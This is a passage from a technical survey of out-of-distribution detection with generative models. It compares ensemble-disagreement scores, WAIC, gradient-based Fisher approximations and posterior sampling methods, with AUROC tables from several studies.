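Settings that give x a higher likelihood than average become more plausible, and the others become less so. For a sampled setting θₘ, the last factor is approximately M · wₘ, so weighting the old posterior's samples by wₘ makes them approximate the new posterior. Statisticians call D the effective sample size. In the example, the five samples are equivalent to about four from the new posterior after the familiar input, but only one after the unfamiliar input.

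The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two posteriors measures the same change in nats. It has two versions, depending on which posterior comes first, and both can be estimated from the five numbers:

KL(new ‖ old) ≈ log M − H(w)

KL(old ‖ new) ≈ log of averaged likelihood − mean log-likelihood

Glazunov and Zarras's entropy is thus the first version with its sign reversed and a constant added. The second version compares the averaged likelihood with the average of the logarithms, which makes the averaged likelihood informative about disagreement. Both versions are about 0.1 nats for the familiar input, but for the unfamiliar input the first is 1.6 nats and the second is 19.4 nats.

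These last two figures are probably far too low. If log-likelihoods followed a bell curve across the posterior, both divergences would equal half the variance of the log-likelihoods, or about 150 nats. Five samples cannot show a change that large, because they are unlikely to include the parameter settings that give x the highest likelihood. The first estimate also cannot exceed log M. The variance has no such limit, but it gives the information gain only if the log-likelihoods roughly follow a bell curve.

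Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato prove that D is highest exactly when the sample estimate of KL(old ‖ new) is lowest, and lowest exactly when the estimate is highest, provided no weight falls below some tiny positive value. They call this an equivalence, but it covers only the two extremes. Three models with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have D = 1.5 and a divergence of 0.5 nats. With weights 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, D rises to 2.0, which suggests less change, but the divergence rises to 1.7 nats, which suggests more. A single model that assigns x a very low probability hardly affects D but strongly affects the divergence.

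The same idea underlies active learning, in which a learner chooses the examples that would teach it most. High information gain is a reason to collect an example in active learning, but a reason for distrust in out-of-distribution detection. Active learning usually has to average over unseen outcomes, such as an image's label. Scoring an image with a generative model requires no such average, because the image is itself the outcome. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato do need an average when they score a variational autoencoder's hidden code instead of an image, so they decode the code into 32 possible images and average D over them. This could help programs that search the space of codes for new molecules, for example, because they tend to stray into regions where the codes decode to nonsense.

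### Why WAIC can repeat the original mistake

Published formulas for WAIC differ. Choi and colleagues define it with log-likelihoods but describe the second term as the variance in likelihoods, while Glazunov and Zarras write the whole formula with plain likelihoods. Only the logarithmic form makes sense. With plain likelihoods, the mean for the unfamiliar input would be about e⁻⁶⁹² and the variance about e⁻¹³⁸², so subtracting the variance would have no practical effect and the score would just be the averaged likelihood.

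Statisticians use WAIC to estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source, correcting for the model's overly good fit to its training data. It was not designed to detect strange inputs. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) gives the original version, which subtracts the variance from the log of the averaged likelihood. Choi and colleagues subtract it from the mean log-likelihood instead. They acknowledge the substitution in a footnote and note that, with enough data, the gap between training and test performance is the same for both versions. But with that much data the members nearly agree, so the choice hardly matters, whereas it does matter when they disagree. In the example, the original version gives −1000.4 for the familiar input and −996.6 for the unfamiliar one, so it wrongly scores the unfamiliar input higher.

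Choi and colleagues' version ranks two inputs correctly only if

variance for the unfamiliar input − variance for the familiar input > lead in mean log-likelihood

The unfamiliar input's mean log-likelihood is 289 nats higher than the familiar input's. Its variance of 305 is just enough to outweigh that lead, but halving the standard deviation cuts the variance to 76. The models still clearly disagree, with a standard deviation fifteen times as high as for the familiar input, but WAIC doesn't reflect this because the difference in means outweighs the variance. Glazunov and Zarras give the same explanation for real ensembles: likelihoods vary so much between images that this variation hides the differences between models on a single image.

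The condition also suggests why WAIC sometimes works surprisingly well. Choi and colleagues expected it to fail on house numbers. When they fitted ten Gaussians to slightly different samples, WAIC was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance, as density does, so it could not have flagged a point at the centre as atypical. Yet WAIC did reject house numbers when they used an ensemble of five Glows trained on CIFAR-10. In the 2018 experiments, the log-likelihood of house numbers was about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, higher than that of photographs. To outweigh that difference, the variance across models must be 2,290 higher for house numbers than for photographs. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, this takes a standard deviation of only about 48 nats if the models nearly agree on photographs. That is 0.02 bits per dimension, around 1% of what Glow needs to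 encode a house number.

But squaring also makes WAIC depend on the unit of log-likelihood. If we divide all log-likelihoods by 3,072 to get nats per dimension, the mean shrinks by that factor and the variance by its square, so WAIC nearly equals the mean log-likelihood. Total nats are the natural unit in the original statistical setting, where the variance approximates a specific correction, but no such derivation determines how to weight the two terms for an out-of-distribution input.

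Small ensembles make this balance uncertain because they estimate the variance imprecisely. If log-likelihoods are normally distributed across models and five of them have a sample variance of 305, the 95% confidence interval for the true variance runs from about 110 to 2,500. The break-even point of 289 lies well inside that interval. *Resultant* (2024) also notes that the mean log-likelihood of an ensemble of about five models may separate the two datasets better or worse than a given single model does, so WAIC is not guaranteed to improve on that model's plain likelihood.

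### Reading disagreement from one model's gradient

Training many models is expensive, but if the plausible settings all lie close to the trained one, we can estimate how much they disagree without visiting them. Let θ̂ be the trained setting and g(x) the gradient of log p(x | θ) at θ̂, which lists how fast the log-likelihood of x changes with each parameter. For small changes,

log p(x | θ) ≈ log p(x | θ̂) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ̂)

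If Σ is the covariance matrix of the posterior, it follows that

Var[log p(x | θ)] ≈ g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x)

Models disagree strongly about an input if its likelihood is sensitive to parameters that the training data leave uncertain. We can check the formula on the bell curve with unknown mean μ. At μ = 0, the gradient is x and the posterior variance is 1/n, so the formula gives x²/n. The exact answer was x²/n + 1/(2n²). With five measurements and x = 4, the formula gives 3.20 and the exact answer is 3.22.

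*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies how individual training examples affect a model, using a result that gives this variance a second meaning. As one example gains weight in the training data, the posterior mean of another input's log-likelihood rises at a rate equal to the covariance between the two log-likelihoods. If both are the same input x, the covariance is a variance. The models' disagreement about x is therefore the rate at which their average log-likelihood for x would start to rise if x entered the training data, so they disagree little when they have little left to learn from x.

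To use the gradient formula, we need Σ. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, so the distribution is narrow where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is flat. For a model that fits well, the Hessian is roughly n times the Fisher information matrix

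F = E[g(y) g(y)ᵀ]

where the average is over inputs y generated by the model. This gives

Var[log p(x | θ)] ≈ g(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(x) / n

The average of g(x)ᵀF⁻¹g(x) over the model's own samples equals the number of parameters P, so the typical variance for a familiar input is P/n. The variance terms in the original WAIC likewise add up to roughly P when the data determine all the parameters.

This calculation fails for large networks because their training loss does not change along some directions in parameter space, so the Hessian has no inverse. A common remedy, damping, adds a constant γ to the Hessian's diagonal. Kreer and colleagues note that this is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the trained parameters. But a flat direction then has posterior variance 1/γ, so the estimate depends on the choice of γ. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural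 Networks* (2021) includes a similar constant in its matrix and uses the result to measure how far a network's output would shift under plausible changes to its parameters.

In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) treats the flat directions as the main source of information. Miani's posterior has variance 1 along every flat direction and 0 along all the others. For a log-likelihood, the disagreement would then equal the squared length of the part of g(x) that lies in the flat directions. This closely fits the argument from missing information, since the training data provide no information about changes to the model in those directions. Miani also assumes that the data determine the model exactly in every other direction, and concedes that the Bayesian assumptions behind the posterior are extreme.

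The formula is also limited because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to one trained model's parameters. Networks trained from different starting points may end up with very different parameters, and one model's gradient contains no information about how the others would score the input.

### A layer-by-layer approximation

The Fisher matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the matrix would take up about 7,700 terabytes for a Glow model with 44 million parameters. To shrink it, *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) compresses its most important directions, so that memory use grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Gupta,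 Meyer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a random subset of the parameters, and finds that the last layer alone is not enough.

Dauncey and colleagues simplify much further. They estimated small pieces of the matrix from 1,024 generated images and found that the diagonal entries were about five times as large as the others, on average. They therefore treat each layer's block as a multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces the calculation to the squared length of the gradient in that layer:

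fⱼ(x) = ‖gⱼ(x)‖²

The approximation is rougher than one might infer from the factor of five, because in a layer with thousands of parameters, each diagonal entry shares its row with thousands of off-diagonal entries that together could easily outweigh it.

Gradients in some layers are orders of magnitude larger than in others and would dominate a simple sum of the fⱼ. Dauncey and colleagues therefore compute log fⱼ for held-out familiar images and fit a normal distribution to each layer's values. A new image's score is its negative log joint density under these distributions, treating the layers as independent. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, but the correlation fades quickly with distance.

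The method needs one trained model and one gradient per image. It is related to the variance formula but does not compute it. The method also treats an unusually small gradient as suspicious, whereas in the variance formula a small gradient would mean that the plausible models agree.

Dauncey and colleagues tested it on every pairing of five image datasets and compared it only with the typicality test. The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, for single images in six of the twenty pairings.

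| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Glow, typicality | Glow, gradients | Diffusion, typicality | Diffusion, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.0 | 87.5 | 90.1 | 55.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 36.8 | 51.6 | 34.1 | 56.6 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 87.4 | 98.8 | 93.6 | 99.0 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 77.3 | 94.6 | 69.7 | 96.4 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 99.2 | 95.4 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 41.4 | 47.1 |

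The gradient score was better in 17 of the 20 pairings with Glow and in 10 with the diffusion model. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having 1,353 layers to measure, compared with the diffusion model's 276. They also used only the diffusion model's last denoising step, because the full likelihood bound takes about a minute per image, so the score left out most of the model's computation. Scoring five images together helped a great deal in some cases. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient score's AUROC for batches of CelebA faces was 95.3%, compared with 47.4% for typicality.

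The weak results with ImageNet and CIFAR-10 may not reflect a flaw in the method. Both datasets contain photographs of many kinds of subjects, and Dauncey and colleagues question whether a detector should be expected to tell the two datasets apart.

Unlike likelihoods, gradients do not depend on the coordinates used to describe the data, which is one clear theoretical advantage. When Dauncey and colleagues converted twenty CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, the log-likelihood shifted by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. Differences of that size could reverse many likelihood rankings. But the shift does not depend on the model's parameters, so it vanishes from the gradient with respect to them.

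A change of coordinates adds the same amount to every ensemble member's log-likelihood for a given image. This leaves the measures of disagreement (D, the entropy and the standard deviation) unchanged, but it changes the averaged likelihood and WAIC. The invariance holds only for models that are already trained, because a network trained from scratch on the converted images could learn something different.

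## How are many plausible models obtained, and how well do they detect unfamiliar data?

Every measure of disagreement requires a set of plausible models to compare. Methods for drawing these models approximately from the posterior differ in how much compute they use and how much of the posterior they cover.

### Four sources of models

The simplest method is to train the same network several times from different random starting points. Choi and colleagues trained five models this way, each on the full training set, which took five times as much computation as training one. A network's training loss has many separate low regions, and different runs can end up in different ones. But each run produces a point estimate, a single model from its region, so the set doesn't show how wide each region is. Choi and colleagues treat the five models as approximate posterior samples because ordinary training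 is random, with each step computed from a small random batch of examples.

Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) takes its samples from a single long run. It treats the parameters as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape with height

U(θ) = −Σ log p(x | θ) − log p(θ), summed over the training examples x

The posterior is proportional to e^(−U), so the most plausible settings lie lowest. Ordinary training would let the ball settle at the bottom. SGHMC gives it a velocity v and repeats two updates:

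v ← (1 − α) · v − η · ∇U(θ) + random noise

θ ← θ + v

Here η is the step size and α is friction. The friction slows the ball and the noise keeps it moving. With small steps and the right balance of friction and noise, the fraction of time the ball spends in each region is about equal to that region's posterior probability. In the bell-curve example with unknown mean μ, U is nμ²/2 plus a constant. The ball would wander around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.45 with five measurements and 0.045 with 500.

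Computing the exact gradient of U would require a pass through all the training data at every step, so SGHMC estimates it from a random batch and scales the batch's contribution up to the size of the full dataset. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato used this method for variational autoencoders, with the usual lower bound in place of the log-likelihood. They discarded the first pass through the data and then saved a model after every pass. Models saved so close together probably come from around a single low region of U. The earliest ones may also not have finished training, which would explain some of their disagreement.

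Bayes by Backprop replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and fits it by gradient descent. Each weight gets its own bell curve, independent of the others, which doubles the number of parameters to learn. At every step, training draws random weights from these curves and adjusts the curves to maximise

E_q[log p(𝒟 | θ) + log p(θ) − log q(θ)]

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, the second rewards weights that are plausible under the prior, and the third rewards wide curves. After training, one can draw any number of models from q. But assuming the weights are independent can make these models far too similar. If two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the best independent curves each have a variance of only 0.02.

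Glazunov and Zarras, who applied this method to autoencoders, may have had the opposite problem. Their published objective sums the log-likelihood over one batch without scaling it up to the full training set, and it doesn't scale down the other two terms to match. If their code does the same, q is as wide as if the training set contained only one batch. With batches of 100 from a dataset of 60,000, the standard deviation in the bell-curve example would be about 24 times too large.

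SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) uses the random movement of ordinary training. It records the parameters after each pass through the data, θ₁ to θ_T, and fits a Gaussian with mean θ̄ and covariance C:

θ̄ = (1/T) · Σ θᵢ

C = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ (θᵢ − θ̄)(θᵢ − θ̄)ᵀ

Each new model is a sample from this Gaussian. The full covariance matrix is too large to store, so Glazunov and Zarras approximated it from the last 40 passes. This approximation can capture correlations in at most 40 directions. The Gaussian's width depends on the learning rate as well as the data, because larger training steps scatter the recorded parameters more widely.

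In the experiments, SWAG added almost nothing to the training time. Bayes by Backprop took up to five times as long as ordinary training, and SGHMC was somewhat faster than Bayes by Backprop but far slower than SWAG. Even a method that takes five times as long can use less total training time than training more than five models separately. Scoring takes the same amount of compute with all four methods, because every model has to score every input.

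### Sampling the decoder, or the encoder too

In a variational autoencoder, only the decoder defines the likelihood. The encoder, with parameters φ, proposes K codes for the estimate

p̂(x) = (1/K) · Σ p(x | zₖ, θ) · p(zₖ) / q(zₖ | x, φ)

A posterior over the decoder's parameters therefore covers all the uncertainty about the density. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's first variant trains one encoder and samples only decoders, as Glazunov and Zarras also do. But an encoder trained on clothing may assign high probability to the wrong codes for a handwritten digit, and all the decoders then have to use those codes. The second variant pairs each sampled decoder with a sampled encoder. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato admit that a distribution over encoders may seem conceptually odd, but argue that it captures uncertainty about which codes fit an input.

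With either variant, some of the measured disagreement may come from errors in estimating the densities rather than from differences between them. If the encoder proposes poor codes, p̂ varies a lot from one set of codes to the next, so even two identical decoders could give different values of p̂ for the same unfamiliar image. This noise might improve detection, but it isn't uncertainty about the decoder's parameters, and more training data would not necessarily reduce it.

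### Five Glow models and a puzzle

Choi and colleagues trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 and compared the WAIC score with a single model's likelihood. The table shows the AUROC in per cent.

| Unfamiliar images | One Glow, likelihood | Five Glows, WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 7.5 | 100 |
| CelebA | 75.6 | 99.7 |
| ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10, flipped left to right | 50.1 | 50.0 |
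| CIFAR-10, flipped top to bottom | 50.6 | 50.4 |

A mirrored photograph of a horse is still an ordinary photograph, so 50% is a reasonable result for the left-to-right flips. Upside-down photographs are unusual, and a classifier-based detector reached 84.2% on them. But WAIC could not distinguish them from upright ones, probably because flipping preserves the local patterns that flows use to predict pixels.

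Choi and colleagues had expected WAIC to fail on SVHN. When it didn't, they looked for an explanation in the codes. A Glow model's codes for CIFAR-10 should lie about 55.4 from the origin, but the average distances for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54. The distances for SVHN and CelebA also varied more between models than those for CIFAR-10. They suggest that the likelihoods of SVHN images may be very sensitive to how the model is initialized and to the details of its architecture.

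This explanation is numerically plausible. A distance r contributes −r²/2 to the log-likelihood, so at r = 50, a change of one unit shifts the log-likelihood by about 50 nats. A variation of one unit would therefore produce the standard deviation of about 48 nats required for WAIC to reject house numbers, unless the volume term cancelled it.

Choi and colleagues also trained ensembles of five autoencoders. With FashionMNIST as the familiar dataset and MNIST as the unfamiliar one, WAIC raised the AUROC from 42.3% to 76.6%. The biggest gain was on adversarial images, which they had altered to get high likelihoods. A single autoencoder trained on MNIST gave an AUROC of 0% on these images, and WAIC gave 100%. In early experiments, however, autoencoders trained on FashionMNIST had done badly on every unfamiliar dataset with both scores. They fixed this by reducing the weight of the second term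 in the training bound to 0.1. They made this change after seeing the failures, which would not be possible for a detector that has to handle unknown data.

Choi and colleagues also used ensembles of generative adversarial networks, which have no likelihood. Each network trains alongside a discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. This training doesn't ensure that a discriminator is right about images unlike either kind, so several discriminators may disagree about them. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the variance of their outputs gave an AUROC of 74.4% for CelebA, compared with 57.2% for one discriminator. For SVHN, the AUROC fell from 68.3% with one discriminator to 62.3% with the ensemble. The FashionMNIST results for these ensembles are probably a copying error, since they are identical to the results of a different score for autoencoders on all eight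 test sets.

### Posterior samples of autoencoders

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato compared their disagreement score D with WAIC and plain likelihood, using the same autoencoder architecture for every method. In the last column, the model was trained on eight of FashionMNIST's ten kinds of clothing and tested on detecting the other two.

| Score | FashionMNIST against MNIST | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Eight kinds of clothing against two |
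|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 55.7 | 57.4 | 56.5 |
| WAIC, five separate models | 54.1 | 29.3 | 44.6 |
| D, sampled decoders | 90.4 | 80.7 | 69.3 |
| D, sampled encoders and decoders | 92.1 | 81.4 | 68.3 |

D performs much better than the alternatives in every column, although it is only moderately good at detecting new kinds of clothing. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato conclude that sampling encoders helps when the unfamiliar images are very different from the training images, and that a fixed encoder works better when they are similar. But the evidence for this is weak, because the two variants differ by less than two percentage points and they report no spread across repeated training runs.

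The comparison with WAIC is also not quite fair. D used samples from SGHMC and WAIC used five separately trained models, so either the score or the source of the models could account for the gap. Glazunov and Zarras removed this ambiguity by computing every score from the same 200 sampled decoders. They also tested each pair of datasets in both directions. These are their results with SGHMC:

| Score | FashionMNIST against MNIST | MNIST against FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
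|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged likelihood | 40.4 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 57.1 |
| WAIC | 55.8 | 99.9 | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| D | 95.3 | 97.3 | 80.4 | 85.3 |
| Entropy of the weights | 97.3 | 98.5 | 84.6 | 87.9 |
| Standard deviation | 99.6 | 99.9 | 92.5 | 94.7 |

The scores all use the same models, so the differences in results come from the choice of score. The standard deviation does best or ties for best in every column. Its lead over D and the entropy is largest on colour images, which fits the concern that scores based on weights lose information once one model dominates. Bayes by Backprop gave similar results, with 90.0% for the standard deviation on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

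SWAG did much worse. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the standard deviation and WAIC both had an AUROC of 19.9%. In the reverse direction, both had an AUROC of 80.4%. The matching figures suggest that the sampled decoders differed so much that the variance far outweighed the mean log-likelihood, leaving WAIC to rank images by variance alone.

Measured by standard deviation, the decoders disagreed more about clothing than about digits in roughly 80% of pairs, whether they had trained on clothing or on digits. The amount of disagreement therefore depended on the kind of image and hardly at all on familiarity. D and the entropy still reached 80.0% and 82.5% for FashionMNIST against MNIST. A few badly damaged decoders could explain the difference, because a decoder that gives an image an extremely low likelihood greatly increases the standard deviation but has almost no weight in D or the entropy.

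### Conflicting results for WAIC

Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the original WAIC result for their 2019 paper on typicality. Their five Glow models gave images of house numbers WAIC scores that overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 photographs or were higher. Choi's team had used a different optimiser and had stopped training early based on a validation set, but neither difference affected the outcome. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also found that WAIC performed poorly with Glow, even though Alexander Alemi was an author of both that paper and the original.

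The table shows the WAIC results for three pairs of datasets. The likelihood column gives the averaged likelihood for Glazunov and Zarras, and a single model's likelihood for the others.

| Familiar against unfamiliar | Experiment | Models | Likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Choi and colleagues | Glow | 7.5 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | 6.4 | 14.3 |
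| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Glazunov and Zarras | Autoencoder | 60.4 | 62.4 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | Autoencoder | 57.4 | 29.3 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Glazunov and Zarras | Autoencoder | 57.1 | 62.2 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | Choi and colleagues | Autoencoder | 42.3 | 76.6 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | Autoencoder | 55.7 | 54.1 |
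| FashionMNIST against MNIST | Glazunov and Zarras | Autoencoder | 40.4 | 55.8 |

The type of model does not explain the conflict, because the best and worst results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN both come from Glow. The direction of the test does not explain it either, since autoencoders gave 29.3% and 62.2% for the same direction. A difference in formulas is also unlikely to explain it. Glazunov and Zarras print WAIC without logarithms, but they must have computed the logarithmic version, because the printed version would nearly match the averaged likelihood and their results for the two scores differ.

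The most likely cause is how much the models in each set happened to differ. For house numbers under Glow, the result changes at a standard deviation of only about 0.02 bits per dimension, so small details of training could put an ensemble above or below that threshold. For example, Nalisnick and colleagues initialized the last layer of each coupling network to zero, so all their runs began from similar functions and may have ended up more alike.

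Researchers can also make models disagree by mixing different kinds. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) tests WAIC with five Glows, including a constant-volume flow and a model trained on images with added noise. The variance across such a set partly reflects deliberate differences in design and training data, so it does not measure epistemic uncertainty alone.

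### Disagreement under a strong reversal

The results for D and the standard deviation look more consistent than those for WAIC, but they come from autoencoders whose likelihoods performed close to chance on the colour images. In a master's thesis, *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology*, Raya (2020) tested the same scores on autoencoders that showed the full reversal. Raya used ten SGHMC samples and, separately, ten independently trained models. The Bernoulli and Gaussian labels refer to the distribution the decoder assigns to each pixel.

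| Familiar against unfamiliar | One model, likelihood | SGHMC, standard deviation | Separate models, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST, Bernoulli | 59.9 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST, Gaussian | 99.2 | 97.2 | 99.4 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 84.6 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 11.9 | 28.6 | 24.8 |
| Healthy against tumour tissue | 14.7 | 39.9 | 14.0 |

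Disagreement again worked very well for clothing against digits, though a single model with a Gaussian decoder did about as well. It failed on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the models disagreed more about the photographs they had trained on than about house numbers. D did little better, at 34.3% with SGHMC and 29.6% with separate models. Raya reports 72.1% for the entropy with SGHMC, but the same column gives 10.1% for clothing against digits, where D gives 94.7%. Since D and the entropy come from the same weights and usually rise and fall together, the entropy figures are not reliable.

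Raya's decoder probably contributed to the failure. It is Gaussian with a fixed variance, so the log-likelihood depends on the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction. If the reconstruction error is e and a second decoder's output differs from the first's by a small amount δ, the log-likelihood changes by about e · δ. The same δ therefore produces more disagreement about images that are hard to reconstruct. House numbers are smooth and easy to reconstruct, so the models can agree about them without having learned anything about them. Disagreement then has the same bias towards simple images that it was meant to avoid.

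The tissue images are patches from slides of lymph nodes, and detecting tumours in them is closer to a practical use than telling photographs from house numbers. Neither set of models did better than guessing. Raya had more success with Morningstar and colleagues' method, which computes several statistics from one trained model and checks whether their values are common among the training images. It reached 84.3% with five statistics and 80.6% with the likelihood alone. The method uses no ensemble and does not estimate epistemic uncertainty.

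### Tests beyond small images

None of these experiments used images larger than 32 by 32 pixels. More recent work, such as *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) and the 2026 paper by Gupta and colleagues, applies approximate posteriors to diffusion models.

Choi and colleagues ran one test on data other than images, using 492 fraudulent and 492 normal credit card transactions. A single autoencoder trained on normal transactions reached an AUROC of 94.6%, and WAIC with an ensemble reached 94.7%. A classifier trained on examples of fraud reached 99.1%. The ensemble added almost nothing here, where the single model's likelihood already worked well.

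Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato tested whether D can detect unfamiliar codes in an autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST. No true labels exist for such codes, so they decoded each one into images and measured how much five clothing classifiers disagreed about them. They labelled the half of the codes with the least disagreement as familiar. D matched these labels better than two scores based on the position of the code. But the labels come from disagreement among models, which favours D because it also measures disagreement among models. The test codes had a standard deviation of 100 in each dimension, compared with 1 under the autoencoder's prior, so even the "familiar" half lay far outside the region where the decoder had trained.

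## When do many models agree and still not know?

Disagreement reveals only the errors on which the members of an ensemble differ. If p* is the true density, each member's log-likelihood for an input can be written as

log p(x | θₘ) = log p*(x) + c(x) + dₘ(x)

where c(x) is the members' average error and dₘ(x) is the rest of member m's error. The spread of the log-likelihoods equals the spread of dₘ(x), whatever the size of c(x). Members usually share an architecture, a training set and a training method, so c(x) can be large. If a flow overrates smooth images because it predicts each pixel from its neighbours, five copies with different starting points will probably all do so.

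### Data at −1 and +1

A model with one parameter can show the problem. Suppose half of our measurements are −1 and half are +1, and we fit a bell curve with variance 1 and unknown mean μ. The average is 0, so the fitted density peaks at 0, where there are no data. With a flat prior, the posterior for μ depends only on the number of measurements, n, and their average, so its variance is 1/n, just as it would be if the data followed a bell curve. The variance of the log-likelihood at a point x is again x²/n + 1/(2n²).

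| | At 0 | At −1 or +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted density | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Variance of the log-likelihood, n = 100 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| WAIC, n = 100 | −0.92 | −1.43 |
| Variance of the log-likelihood, n = 10,000 | 0.000000005 | 0.0001 |

Likelihood, disagreement and WAIC all rank the input 0 as the most familiar. With 100 measurements, disagreement between the models is about 200 times greater at the data than in the empty gap, and with 10,000 it is about 20,000 times greater. Refitting the model to fresh samples would not help, because the fitted means would also scatter around 0 with variance 1/n.

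As measurements accumulate, the posterior over μ narrows on μ = 0. All the candidate models are wrong, but this one has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. The posterior does not represent uncertainty about whether a single bell curve is the right family.

WAIC also fails in the similar example from *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, where the clusters have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the bell curve's variance is fitted too. Fitting the variance adds roughly (x² − 1)²/(2n) to the variance of the log-likelihood. With 100 measurements, disagreement at 0 rises to about 0.005, still only half the disagreement at the clusters.

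Low disagreement means that the models have little left to learn from an input. This can happen because they were trained on many similar inputs, or because their design prevents them from learning more. The second reason applies at 0, where the density is already about as high as a bell curve with variance 1 can reach.

### Errors that pass for noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this problem affects every method that reads epistemic uncertainty from a spread of predictions. For squared error, the expected loss at an input is

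noise + bias² + variance

The bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over many training sets and random seeds, and the variance is the scatter of individual predictions around that average. Both are epistemic because more knowledge could reduce them, but the spread of the models' predictions reflects only the variance.

They demonstrated this with ten networks trained on a synthetic curve. On the left, the curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise, and on the right it is smooth but very noisy. Each network predicted both the curve and the noise level. On the left, the networks all missed the curve in much the same way, and training raised their predicted noise to account for the error. The ensemble's estimates there were therefore high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty, when the opposite was true.

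The ensemble also missed part of the variance. Its ten networks shared one training set, so they differed only in their random seeds. When Jiménez and colleagues redrew the training set 20 times and trained ten networks on each, the predictions varied more than the ensemble had indicated. Other methods generally underestimated this variation too, including ensembles trained on resampled versions of one dataset. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. That is sensible for a well-trained ensemble, but a crude posterior approximation can also overestimate it, as probably happened with SWAG's widely scattered decoders.

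*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) partly defends reported spreads by proposing that one can trust them if they pass a calibration test, but the test checks only the mean prediction. It groups the inputs for which a classifier reports the same distribution over probabilities. The variance of that distribution should equal the average squared distance between probabilities drawn from it and the actual frequency of the outcome in the group. That average always equals the variance plus the squared gap between the frequency and the mean prediction, so a classifier passes whenever its mean is right, whatever variance it reports. For a fair coin, a spike at 1/2 and a flat distribution over all probabilities both pass.

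### Certainty that comes from the prior

Approximate inference misses some of the disagreement between models. The Laplace approximation and methods like Bayes by Backprop usually describe a single low-loss region of parameter space, so they leave out equally plausible settings in other regions. Exact inference would include those settings, but *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows that it still need not produce disagreement far from the data. For example, if only two functions are possible and they differ everywhere, data from one small region are enough to identify the right one and remove all uncertainty, even where nothing has been measured.

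What happens far from the data depends on the prior over functions. A Gaussian process makes this prior explicit through a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between a function's values at two inputs. After one noise-free observation at x₁, the variance of the function at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / k(x₁, x₁)

The RBF (radial basis function) kernel, exp(−(x − x₁)²/2l²), makes the covariance fade with distance. The variance is 0 at x₁, 0.63 at distance l, and almost back to its original value of 1 at distance 3l. People hope for this behaviour from a Bayesian network. The kernel x · x′ describes straight lines through the origin. One observation away from the origin fixes the slope, so the variance is 0 everywhere, even far from x₁.

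Infinitely wide networks with suitable random weights are Gaussian processes, so D'Angelo and Henning could perform exact inference on them. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training inputs, and results from finite networks were consistent with this. Their experiments concern networks that predict an output, but the same reasoning applies to density models, such as constant-volume flows, for which an approximate formula assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers under every parameter setting.

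### Disagreement as networks and ensembles grow

In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) tested two expectations about disagreement between models. It should fall as the training set grows, and it should rise as the network gets larger, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained classifiers of about five widths on between 0.5% and 100% of the training data. They measured disagreement by mutual information, the epistemic part of the usual entropy-based division of uncertainty.

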